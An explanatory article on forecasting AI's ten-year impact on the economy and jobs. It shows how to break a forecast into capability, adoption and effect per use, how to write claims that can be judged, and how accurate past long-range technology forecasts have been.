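# Forecasting and judging AI's impact on society over ten years: how far hype and results diverge

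## What is predicted, and what counts as a gap

Forecasts of AI's impact on society are estimates of how much artificial intelligence will change output, jobs, teaching, research or other parts of life by a certain date. People have made them for as long as the field has existed, and many more since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. ChatGPT is a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program that learns to write text and computer code from large amounts of text. Newer systems also work as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Treasuries use forecasts of AI's impact to project tax revenue, companies use them to decide what to build, and students rely on them, usually unwritten, when choosing a degree.

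AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) lists estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth over the next decade, ranging from 0.1% to 30%. Some of that range reflects real disagreement, but a good part of it comes from people using the same words to predict different things.

### Four claims in one sentence

The prediction that AI will change everything within ten years contains four claims, any of which could turn out false even if the others are true.

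Capability is what an AI system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that purpose. Exams and benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) measure it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the bar exam to show that a good score may be weak evidence of how well a system would do professional work. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of test takers, but the exam relies heavily on recall of legal knowledge, which suits a language model, and tests much less of the judgement needed to prepare a legal filing.

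Adoption covers how widely the technology is used, measured as a share of people, firms or working hours, and how intensively. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most of them used it rarely, so it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown a great deal since then, but adoption figures still depend heavily on whether they count people or hours.

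Another predicted quantity is the effect per use, meaning the minutes saved and the errors avoided or added when someone does a task with AI instead of without it. The same study estimated the resulting rise in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Each end of that range is a quarter of the corresponding share of hours, which implies a gain of about 25% for each hour of work with AI. Real gains can fall well short of what tests suggest. The hospital software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during testing the tool was partly relying on a diagnosis a doctor had already made.

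The effect on society is the change in national output, wages and employment once all these uses add up and people react to them. It does not follow automatically from the rest. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's in-house institute, compares a worker who does a task faster with AI's help and a machine that does the task alone. If the cost of the task falls by the same amount in both cases, total productivity rises by roughly the same amount too. But when the machine does the task alone, all the wages once paid for it go to the owners of capital. A forecaster can therefore predict productivity correctly and still be badly wrong about what happens to the people who used to do the work.

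Most forecasters address only part of this chain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, separates three dates: when a capability first exists, when widely used products include it, and when it measurably affects productivity or labour markets. Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists usually forecast its effects. So a researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on work before 2045 may both be right. Forecasts also vary with the wording of the question, even within one group. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and for the full automation of labour it was 2116. These forecasts are now old, but the 69-year gap arose within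 a single survey, whose organisers randomly assigned respondents to one question or the other.

### Who makes the forecasts

The largest estimates mostly come from people in or near the AI laboratories. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that AI could push economic growth to about 10–15% a year. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* lists this figure with similar ones. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that prepares budget projections for the US Congress, has a very small estimate. It expects output in 2036 to be 1% higher than it would have been without AI, as Fortune (2026) reported.

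Banks, consultancies and international bodies make many of the forecasts between these extremes. AI Frontiers reports that the bank Goldman Sachs projects AI will add 1.5% to productivity growth each year, while the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, projects barely 0.5% in its models. Academic economists' forecasts span almost the whole range. Narayanan and Kapoor represent sceptics who accept that AI will eventually have large effects but expect them to take decades.

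Forecasting panels instead put the same questions to many people. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and AI policy, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with a documented record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. Most of those on the panel had finished in the top 2% of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

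Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about AI's long-run economic effects even when the survey fixed how capable AI would become, and that this explained more of the spread in their forecasts than disagreement about capability did. Cunningham, an economist, had proposed in 2025 that forecasters differ mostly about capability. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) sorts the debate into "transformationalists" and "skeptics" and traces the split to beliefs about history, such as how far ahead one can sensibly predict and whether technical progress keeps accelerating. It relies on a reading of the debate and has no survey data, but its conclusion is consistent with the survey's findings.

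### The gap

The gap is the forecast impact minus the realised impact, on a stated measure at a stated date. It is positive when the forecast was too high and negative when it was too low, so a sceptic who dismissed a technology that later proved important has a negative gap.

The words "on a stated measure" are needed because people often compare figures that measure different things. The economist Daron Acemoglu projects a total productivity gain of 0.71% over ten years, while scenarios from his colleague Anton Korinek reach growth of 18% a year. AI Frontiers describes a 25-fold difference between them, but dividing an annual rate by a ten-year total doesn't give a meaningful ratio.

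Realised impact is the measured change in an outcome people care about, compared with what would have happened without the technology, which economists call the counterfactual. For example, CBO (2026) expects US growth to moderate in later years, with generative AI raising it through faster productivity growth and an ageing population lowering it. Someone who looked only at the growth rate in 2036 might see a slowdown and conclude that AI had done nothing, even if the 1% projection had proved exactly right.

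Nobody can observe a counterfactual, so analysts have to estimate it, and their estimates have errors. Korinek and colleagues assume that the US economy would grow by 2% a year without AI. If the true figure were 1.8%, anyone using that assumption would underestimate AI's contribution by 0.2 percentage points a year. That error is large compared with the effect in their mildest scenario, where AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030.

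### Three errors inside the gap

For many purposes, the direct impact of AI is the product of three numbers: the share of work it can do, the share of that work for which people use it, and the effect of each use. Korinek and colleagues build their productivity estimates in much this way. An error in the final figure must then come from an error in the estimate of capability, adoption, or effect per use, or in more than one of them.

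Suppose a consultant predicts that in ten years AI will be able to help with 50% of all tasks in an economy, that workers will use it on 60% of those tasks, and that using it will cut the time a task takes by 30%. The forecast saving is 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.30, or 9% of all working time. Ten years later, AI can help with 60% of tasks, workers use it on 20% of those, and using it cuts the time a task takes by 15%.

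| | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can help with (capability) | 50% | 60% | 0.83 |
| Share of those tasks done with AI (adoption) | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Time saved on each (effect per use) | 30% | 15% | 2 |
| Working time saved overall | 9% | 1.8% | 5 |

The forecast was five times too high, a gap of 7.2 percentage points, even though the consultant underestimated the technology. An engineer will remember that AI turned out better than predicted, while an economist will remember that the promised savings never came, and both will be right.

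The ratios in the last column multiply to give the total (0.83 × 3 × 2 = 5), which makes them the cleanest way to divide the error among its sources. In percentage points, each source's share depends on the order in which the errors are corrected. If the consultant's capability figure is corrected first, then adoption, then the time saving, adoption accounts for all 7.2 points of the gap and the other two errors cancel out. In the reverse order, adoption accounts for only 3 points. Anyone who reports the errors in points should therefore give the order.

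A gap of zero doesn't show that every part of a forecast was right, because errors can cancel out. Suppose a rival forecast had predicted 30% of tasks, 20% adoption and a 30% saving. Multiplied together, these also give the correct 1.8%, even though the capability figure is half its true value and the saving is twice its true value. That match was luck, and there is no particular reason to expect the errors to cancel out again.

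The multiplication works only if all the shares are weighted the same way, here by hours, because a thousand trivial tasks may take less time than one large one. It leaves out what people do with the hours they save, and any discoveries that come sooner because of AI.

A gap also differs from hype. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* finds no shared meaning for the word "hype". Some people use it for a mood of intense enthusiasm, others for an inflated share price or a claim without rigorous support. For judging forecasts, the most useful definition is a claim about a technology's effects that goes beyond what the evidence available at the time supports. Hype in this sense can be identified as soon as someone makes the claim, while a gap can be identified only once the outcome is known. A claim can therefore be hype and still come true, and a careful forecast can turn out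 to be badly wrong.

### Where a forecast starts, and how to tell whether it was any good

A sensible forecaster starts with a base rate, which is how often similar forecasts or events turned out a given way in the past. Calculating the rate is easy, but deciding which cases are similar is hard. Sarma and colleagues mention that electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across US manufacturing and that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A forecaster who compares AI to factory machinery will therefore start with a slower estimate than one who compares it to consumer software.

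A baseline method is a simple rule, such as "no change" or "the trend continues", that a good forecast should beat. In the data that Karger and colleagues gave their panel, US growth had averaged 2.4% a year over the five years to 2025. The median economist predicted 2.5% for the five years to 2030. If growth is 2.5%, the economists will deserve only slightly more credit than someone who predicted no change, since that forecast would have been off by just 0.1 percentage points.

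Panels also ask for conditional forecasts, which predict one thing on the assumption that another has happened. Karger and colleagues described a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and told respondents that it described capability, not adoption. The economists gave it an average probability of 14%. Their median forecast for growth in the late 2040s if it happened was 3.5% a year. If the scenario does not happen, that forecast cannot be tested. But conditional forecasts allow errors about capability to be judged separately from errors about growth, because the growth figure no longer depends on how likely respondents think the capability is.

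Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls events 70% likely, about seven in ten of them happen. A single forecast cannot show whether someone is well calibrated. If an event they called 70% likely does not happen, the reason may be poor judgement or chance.

### Why ten years is an awkward horizon

A ten-year forecast of AI's impact has to include a forecast of human behaviour, because firms have time to reorganise, schools to rewrite courses and legislatures to intervene. Over one year, a forecaster can consider mainly what the models can do.

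Ten-year forecasts also resolve too slowly for forecasters to learn from them. Calibration needs many resolved forecasts, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of them among the field's main weaknesses. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, do well on short, precise questions but struggle over ten years, partly because a bet ties up money until the question resolves. Early evidence is also of limited help. Korinek told Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the next year or two will show how fast capabilities, diffusion and productivity gains are moving, but in his own model almost all of the divergence between the mild and extreme scenarios comes after 2027. He and his colleagues read the muted labour-market effects so far as consistent with either scenario.

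But ten years is short compared with the time earlier general-purpose technologies took to spread. These are technologies that, like electricity, spread widely, keep improving and prompt further inventions. The consultant's 9% might arrive in year twenty, but the gap at year ten would still be 7.2 points, because the claim was for year ten. AI may well spread faster than electricity did, since software needs no new factories and a capable system might help with its own rollout. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the old delays will recur. Careful studies often include no ten-year forecast. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, largely because they leave out advances in robotics, and Karger and colleagues ask about 2030 and 2050 but no year in between.

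## Rewriting a claim so that it can be judged

A claim about AI can be judged if two people who disagree about the technology would still agree, on the due date, whether it had come true. Few public predictions pass that test as first stated. Most would pass after some rewriting, which means settling seven things before anyone knows the outcome:

1. the outcome, meaning the thing that will change, such as jobs, wages or hours spent on a task;
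2. the population: whose jobs, in which country and which occupations;
3. the measure and its source, with a substitute in case the source disappears;
4. the date;
5. a probability or, for a quantity, a range with a probability attached;
6. the comparison: the value the same measure would probably reach without AI;
7. the judge who will rule on doubtful cases.

Forecasters call the written rules for which source and which value will decide whether a forecast came true "resolution criteria". Writing them is tedious, but people who have tried to grade old forecasts that lacked them provide the best argument for doing it.

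### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, tried to find out how accurate forecasts looking ten or more years ahead had been. He mostly produced a list of reasons why he could learn so little from them.

Many past forecasts were too vague to judge. A 1983 forecast held that large corporate farms with absentee owners would not make up "a significant number" of farms by 2000, but nobody can judge it without first deciding what "large" and "significant" mean. Forecasters in 1964 expected "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 and gave no accuracy figure. Forecasts that give a figure are easy to check with the right data. For example, a 1987 forecast said that 52.0% of German women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990, and a forecaster in 1972 expected 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide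 in the air by 2000.

Vague wording makes a forecast hardest to judge when the technology doesn't exist yet. Another forecast from 1964 was that a central data storage facility with "wide access" would be in use some time between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew throughout those years, so the verdict depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users.

Even a precise forecast can be impossible to judge without suitable data. In 1967 someone predicted that there would be about 232 million Americans aged 14 and over by 2000. The researchers who checked the forecast for Muehlhauser found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted people only from age 15. Agencies also sometimes stop collecting figures or redefine them, so the third item on the list includes a substitute.

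Hardly any of the old forecasters said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Words like "likely" are too vague to stand in for probabilities. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but they told President Kennedy it had a "fair chance", which sounds much higher. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* offers a partial remedy, which is to infer a probability from the forecaster's language and score that. Muehlhauser wanted more validation before relying on it.

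He also found few baselines, which made it hard to tell difficult forecasts from easy ones. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the best-known long-range exercises ever went back to check them, so the forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. Naming a judge and a date at the start strengthens that incentive and helps with the eventual verdict.

### Rewriting the 47% figure

*The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation. The figure became one of the most quoted in the debate about machines and work, but most people who quoted it misinterpreted it.

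Frey and Osborne started from 702 occupations in O*NET, a US government database that describes what each job involves. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 by hand as automatable or not, judging by the technology of the time. They then trained a classifier to predict the labels from nine job characteristics, including manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. The classifier gave each occupation a probability of being automatable. Frey and Osborne classed occupations with a probability above 0.7 as high-risk, and these accounted for 47% of US jobs.

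Frey and Osborne's probability measures how closely an occupation resembles the ones that a group of experts had labelled automatable. It doesn't specify a date or account for wages, laws or customers. They wrote that the high-risk occupations were potentially automatable over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated.

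Their figure is an early measure similar to what economists now call exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could in principle do or speed up. Exposure covers only the capability part of a forecast, so the forecaster still has to estimate adoption and the effect on jobs. A highly exposed occupation may even grow if lower prices bring in enough new customers.

The number also depends on choices that few readers noticed. In a 2016 paper for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked at the tasks that individual workers reported doing, instead of treating everyone in an occupation alike. They kept the 70% threshold and found that 9% of US jobs were at high risk. The hand labels also affect the number. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) describes a survey in which lay people and specialists in AI and robotics reclassified the training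 set. The specialists placed fewer occupations at risk.

In January 2014 The Economist wrote that 47% of jobs could be automated within two decades. It dropped the word "perhaps" from the original claim and turned an unspecified number of years into a deadline. Many later retellings also changed "could" to "will".

A judgeable version has to pick one of two claims. The one closest to the original concerns capability: by the end of 2033, for at least 90% of the high-risk occupations, someone will sell a system that does all the core tasks as reliably as a typical worker and no more expensively, in the view of a majority of a named panel. The one most people thought they were reading concerns employment, and it might look like this:

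| | Frey and Osborne | Judgeable employment claim |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Whether occupations could be automated | Share of US jobs in the occupations rated above 0.7 |
| Population | US jobs in 702 occupations | The same, with the 2013 list frozen |
| Measure and source | The classifier's probabilities | The Bureau of Labor Statistics' yearly survey of employment by occupation, with a conversion table if job codes change |
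| Date | "Perhaps a decade or two" | May 2033 |
| Probability or range | None for job losses | Median 36%, with an 80% chance of 28–44% |
| Comparison | None | 44%, from the trend before 2013 |
| Judge | None | Two named labour economists, with a third to break ties |

The percentages in the last column are invented because the paper provides nothing for those rows. Someone who committed to them would be forecasting an impact of 8 percentage points, the difference between 44% and 36%. If the share in 2033 were 41%, the actual impact would be 3 points and the gap 5, provided the economists still accepted 44% as a fair estimate of what would have happened anyway.

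The capability claim could come true while the employment claim fails, and the employment claim could come true without the capability claim if offshoring eliminated the jobs in the same occupations. Frey and Osborne made no claim about total US employment, so its growth since 2013 neither supports nor refutes their claims.

Even professionals find it hard to include a comparison with what would have happened without AI. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, puts several questions about AI each month to experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about white-collar jobs. It lists six occupations, from lawyers to software developers, names the Bureau of Labor Statistics as the source, and provides for at least three outside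 experts to settle the answer if the data cannot. The median expert expected employment in these occupations to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. Some of that 4.8-point gap could reflect a recession or an ageing workforce, and the paper points out that the panel was not asked to predict AI's effect.

### How wording moves the answer

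A careful definition doesn't guarantee a stable answer. The 69-year gap mentioned earlier, between two forecast dates for when machines will outperform people, comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. They surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 and published the journal version in 2025. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated it as the most recent large survey of experts.

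Some respondents gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others gave dates for "full automation of labor", the point when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the first should imply the second, or nearly. Yet respondents to the 2023 survey expected the second to come decades after the first. The gap was also 75 years in the 2016 survey and 104 years in the 2022 survey.

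Sarma and colleagues explain the later date for full automation by saying that it also requires economic deployment. However, the questionnaire told both groups to think about feasibility, not adoption. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they mention two differences that might have contributed. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And the people asked about full automation had first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had then tried to think of an occupation that would be among the last. Thinking about the hardest job to automate probably leads people to name a later date.

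The form of the answer also affects the forecast. Grace and colleagues asked members of one profession when machine intelligence would arrive, and split them at random into two halves. One half named the year by which it would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The date with a 50% chance was 17 years away for those who named years and 34 for those who named probabilities.

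Forecasts can use the same term but define it differently. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, from the AI Futures Project, defines high-level machine intelligence as being better than humans at every cognitive task, which leaves out plumbing and surgery. The median date among that project's forecasters was 2030, 17 years earlier than the 2047 reported by Grace and colleagues. But the project asked different people at a later time, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the definition.

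Anyone rewriting a claim should therefore quote the full question along with the answer, and compare answers only when the wording matches. Changes in the forecast dates over time are more trustworthy than the dates themselves. Between 2022 and 2023, with nearly identical questionnaires, the date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for all occupations 48 years earlier. AI researchers clearly expected both sooner than they had a year before, however people understand the two phrases.

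### Asking how big AI will be

Narrow questions expose mistakes quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, LEAP's median expert expected the best AI system to score 33% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's set of problems. The problems change, so later scores could be lower, but the experts had evidently been too cautious. However, most people care less about a programming benchmark than about whether AI will matter as much as electricity did.

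LEAP uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver proposed in his book *On the Edge*. Like the earthquake scale, it is roughly logarithmic, so each level has a multiple of the impact of the one below. Level 6 is for a technology of the year, such as the video recorder. Level 7 is for technologies of the decade, such as credit cards and social media, level 8 for those of the century, such as electricity and cars, and level 9 for those of the millennium, such as agriculture and the Industrial Revolution. Level 10 is for events as significant as the rise of humans. Panellists divide 100% probability among the levels according to where they think AI will be by the end of 2040.

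They first did this in the summer of 2025 and did it again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The newer figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| AI's impact by 2040 | Experts, 2025 | Experts, 2026 | Superforecasters, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 9 or 10 | 32% | 35% | 31.5% |
| Level 8 | 31% | 35% | 34% |
| Level 7 or lower | 37% | 30% | 34.5% |

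The experts put 35% on the top two levels in 2026, including 11% on level 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. Individually, 74% of people stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level.

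On a logarithmic scale, the average level can understate the expected impact. Suppose each level has ten times the impact of the one below (Silver's scale is only roughly like this). If level 8 counts as 1 unit, the experts' 2026 answers give 0.35 × 1 for level 8, 0.24 × 10 for level 9 and 0.11 × 100 for level 10. About four fifths of the expected impact then comes from the 11% chance of the most extreme outcome. So although "The average expert expects something like electricity" is a fair summary of the levels, it is a poor guide to the expected impact.

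Nobody will score these answers, because LEAP's instructions state that the question "will not be resolved as it is inherently subjective". Prizes go to the most thoughtful explanations. The question is useful as a record of opinion, and repeating it shows which way opinion is moving, but as a forecast it has the same defect as the 1964 forecasts.

Muehlhauser describes a way to forecast imprecise claims. Forecasters write down the claim, name the people who will later decide whether it came true, and predict their decision. The forecasting site Metaculus did this for the question of whether new "low-energy nuclear reaction" devices would prove effective before 2019. Because the outcome depended on "fairly convincing evidence", two named people would decide, with three physicists in reserve in case they disagreed. The drawback is that forecasters must predict the judges' psychology as well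 as the physics.

LEAP uses judges in several places. For example, it asks whether AI will solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. The question relies on reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes. Five mathematicians then vote on whether the AI's contribution was original and important, and whether the solution would probably have been impossible without it. However, the institute awards a prize only when a proof has stood for two years after publication. If it were equally slow to report a solution, a problem solved in late 2026 could still count as a "no" on the question's first date, the end of 2027.

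### A share of votes reported as a probability

A dispute over LEAP's first report, in November 2025, showed the risks of forecasting a verdict. Panellists read three descriptions of AI in 2030, headed slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid one, AI can write prize-worthy novels and compress years of research into days, weeks or months. The panellists then estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each description as the best match at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues reported as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

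Critics on an online forum objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure of victory. The same applies here. Let *p* be a panellist's probability that progress really will be rapid, *a* the share of the panel that would then choose "rapid", and *b* the share that would choose it anyway if progress were slower. The share the panellist should expect is

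*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

An answer of 23% equals the panellist's own probability of rapid progress if the panellist is certain that the panel will be unanimous and right (*a* = 100%, *b* = 0). If the panellist expects 90% of colleagues to recognise rapid progress (*a* = 90%) and 10% to see it where there is none (*b* = 10%), the same answer implies a probability of 16%. With *a* = 60% and *b* = 5%, it implies 33%. LEAP didn't ask for *a* or *b*, so nobody can calculate what the experts believed from the 23%.

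Some respondents also probably did not answer the question as written. It came with more than two pages of scenarios, and one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. LEAP had already dropped a question about AI in schools from its analysis because forecasters had read it in opposite ways.

Another complaint was that the choices included nothing slower than the "slow" scenario. Even in that scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots could load dishwashers in some homes. Someone who expected less still had to pick "slow" as the nearest match, so the answers for "slow" cannot show how many experts expected AI to stall. The institute's researchers replied that other people thought the slow scenario had practically arrived.

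On the main point, the researchers argued that a plain question about the speed of progress could never be scored, because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. They also argued that a panel's verdict is more reliable than one person's. Those are decent reasons for asking about the panel, but they don't justify reporting the answer as if it were the answer to a different question. The institute had corrected this by early December 2025. In the corrected text, the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The researchers maintained that plenty of other evidence supported the report's main findings, which is fair, since this was one of 18 questions.

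The critics proposed asking each panellist for their own probability first and for a prediction about the panel separately. The Forecasting Research Institute used a different method for artificial general intelligence in LEAP's spring 2026 survey. It defined this as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It then asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The median expert put it at 80% and, if it happens, expected it by 2050. The 80% is still partly a forecast about the panel, but it is a probability because a majority vote either happens or doesn't.

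## Setting a starting estimate from past technology forecasts

Once a claim has a date and a rule for judging it, a forecaster can start from a base rate and adjust it for the specifics of the case. Several researchers have checked old technology forecasts and found success rates ranging from 14% to 89%. Forecasters did better in some fields than in others, but much of the spread comes from differences in what the judges counted as a success.

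### A hundred innovations by 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Richard Albright later had eight people with scientific backgrounds in industry and universities rate each forecast from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better, and about 45 of the 100 passed. The judges gave their best ratings to cheap high-capacity communication, widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. They gave their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

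Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those in computers and communication were right, while every other field scored below about 50%. He attributed this to trends already visible in 1967, when computing and communication equipment was steadily becoming more capable and cheaper. That is plausible, but with 100 forecasts in total, each field has an average of only about 11.

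It is hard to say whether 45% is a good score because, as Muehlhauser (2016) points out in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, there is no poll of other experts from 1967 to compare it with. But he could check the forecasters' confidence. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. They also published a shorter list of "less likely" innovations, with odds that work out at between 17% and 83%, which implies that they gave everything on the main list odds above 83%. On that reading, they expected at least 83 successes and got about 45.

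### Forecasts that name a year

Kahn and Wiener forecast what would happen by a deadline, which is easier than naming the year. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye et al. (2013) checked about 300 forecasts that named a year. A forecast succeeded if it missed by no more than 30% of the time it looked ahead, so one made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that about 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did.

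Muehlhauser then commissioned the same research group to study only forecasts of ten years or more. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, took 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, on subjects from population to space technology, and could check 435. About 35% of those succeeded. This time accuracy didn't fall for longer-range forecasts. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones.

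The 30% rule may hide some decline in accuracy at longer horizons, since it allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one. But Fye et al. used the same rule and found a decline, so the two results conflict. This leaves it unclear whether an estimate for a ten-year claim about AI should start near 38% or near 14%. Mullins had only 47 forecasts of exactly ten years, of which 16 succeeded. With a sample that small, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 22% to 48% for the success rate.

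Success rates varied more by subject than by horizon. Forecasts about the economy succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 37% for technology and 41% for population. That is discouraging for AI forecasts, many of which are about output and jobs. However, only a tenth of the economic forecasts extrapolated from numerical data, the most successful method with a reasonable sample. Forecasts made that way succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for those based on expert opinion.

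These comparisons between methods are less reliable than they look, because the forecasts for each method came from only a few documents. Sixty of the 61 expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report, the one that predicted "reliable" weather forecasts and a central data store. Half of the successful forecasts by numerical extrapolation came from one NASA report. Without that report, the method's success rate drops to just under 40%, about the same as for formal models.

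Mullins also concluded that every method beat an uninformed guess, but the statistics don't support this. Mullins estimated a guesser's success rate by drawing a forecast date at random from the next 36 years and an event date at random from the next 59, which gives a 21% chance of a match. A method passed if it didn't do significantly worse than 21%. Expert opinion scored 17% after Mullins had removed some outliers, and it passed because the shortfall wasn't significant with only 58 forecasts. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, calls the random-guess comparisons in both studies unconvincing. One problem is that the guesser's events always happen eventually, while many real ones never do. A guesser who had to cope with that would probably score below 21%, so the benchmark may be too high, but expert opinion still scored below it.

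### Forecasts of what will exist

Kott and Perconti, both of the US Army Research Laboratory, report much higher accuracy. They collected 81 forecasts of military technology in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a novel by an intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists served as judges, and at least four of them scored each forecast. A forecast counted as entirely true if, in any technologically advanced country, someone had built and tested a complete system, offered it for sale or put it into use, even experimentally. Judges could also give partial credit. The average score was 0.76.

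A single working system anywhere in the world meets this standard, even if no army ever buys it. The judges also finished their assessments about two years before the forecasts were due, and all of them worked in military technology. Kott and Perconti obtained their highest figure, 89%, by counting every forecast that pointed to a promising direction of research. They didn't count important technologies that all five sources had missed, so a forecaster could get a perfect score by listing safe predictions while overlooking an invention that changes warfare. They regard this omission as a more serious limitation than the judges' subjectivity.

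The 0.76 therefore doesn't contradict the 14% from Fye et al. Suppose someone in 1990 predicted a technology for 2020 and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the prediction as a success because the technology existed by the deadline, but under the 30% rule it would be a failure because the technology appeared before 2011.

The study found the same pattern as Albright. Forecasts about collecting, processing or disrupting information scored 0.87 on average, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection scored 0.65. Forecasts about weapons fired at visible targets, such as lasers and electromagnetic guns, scored lowest, at 0.50. The difference between information and physical technologies is unlikely to be due to chance, and it appears in two lists that different people drew up about 30 years apart.

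### Ten years and more in world politics

Unlike these researchers, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) could compare forecasters with a simple rule applied to the same questions. In their paper, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 gave probabilities that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. By 2022 all the answers were known.

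Tetlock and colleagues scored each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. One simple rule predicted no change anywhere, and another gave every country the rate of change that occurred, which nobody could have known beforehand.

| Average error score (lower is better) | Specialists | Other forecasters |
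|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists clearly beat both rules on nuclear weapons at 10 and 25 years. They did no better than non-specialists on borders, although both groups beat the rule based on actual rates of change. Errors also grew two and a half times as fast with forecast length on borders as on nuclear weapons.

So ten-year forecasts can be informative, but the evidence for this comes from favourable conditions. Tetlock and colleagues picked variables that change slowly, and they admit that this made accurate forecasts more likely. The changes in nuclear status involved just three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and only 15 of the forecasters counted as nuclear specialists. AI does not change slowly, but the benefit of combining opinions probably does carry over, since averaging the forecasts improved accuracy, most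 of all at 25 years.

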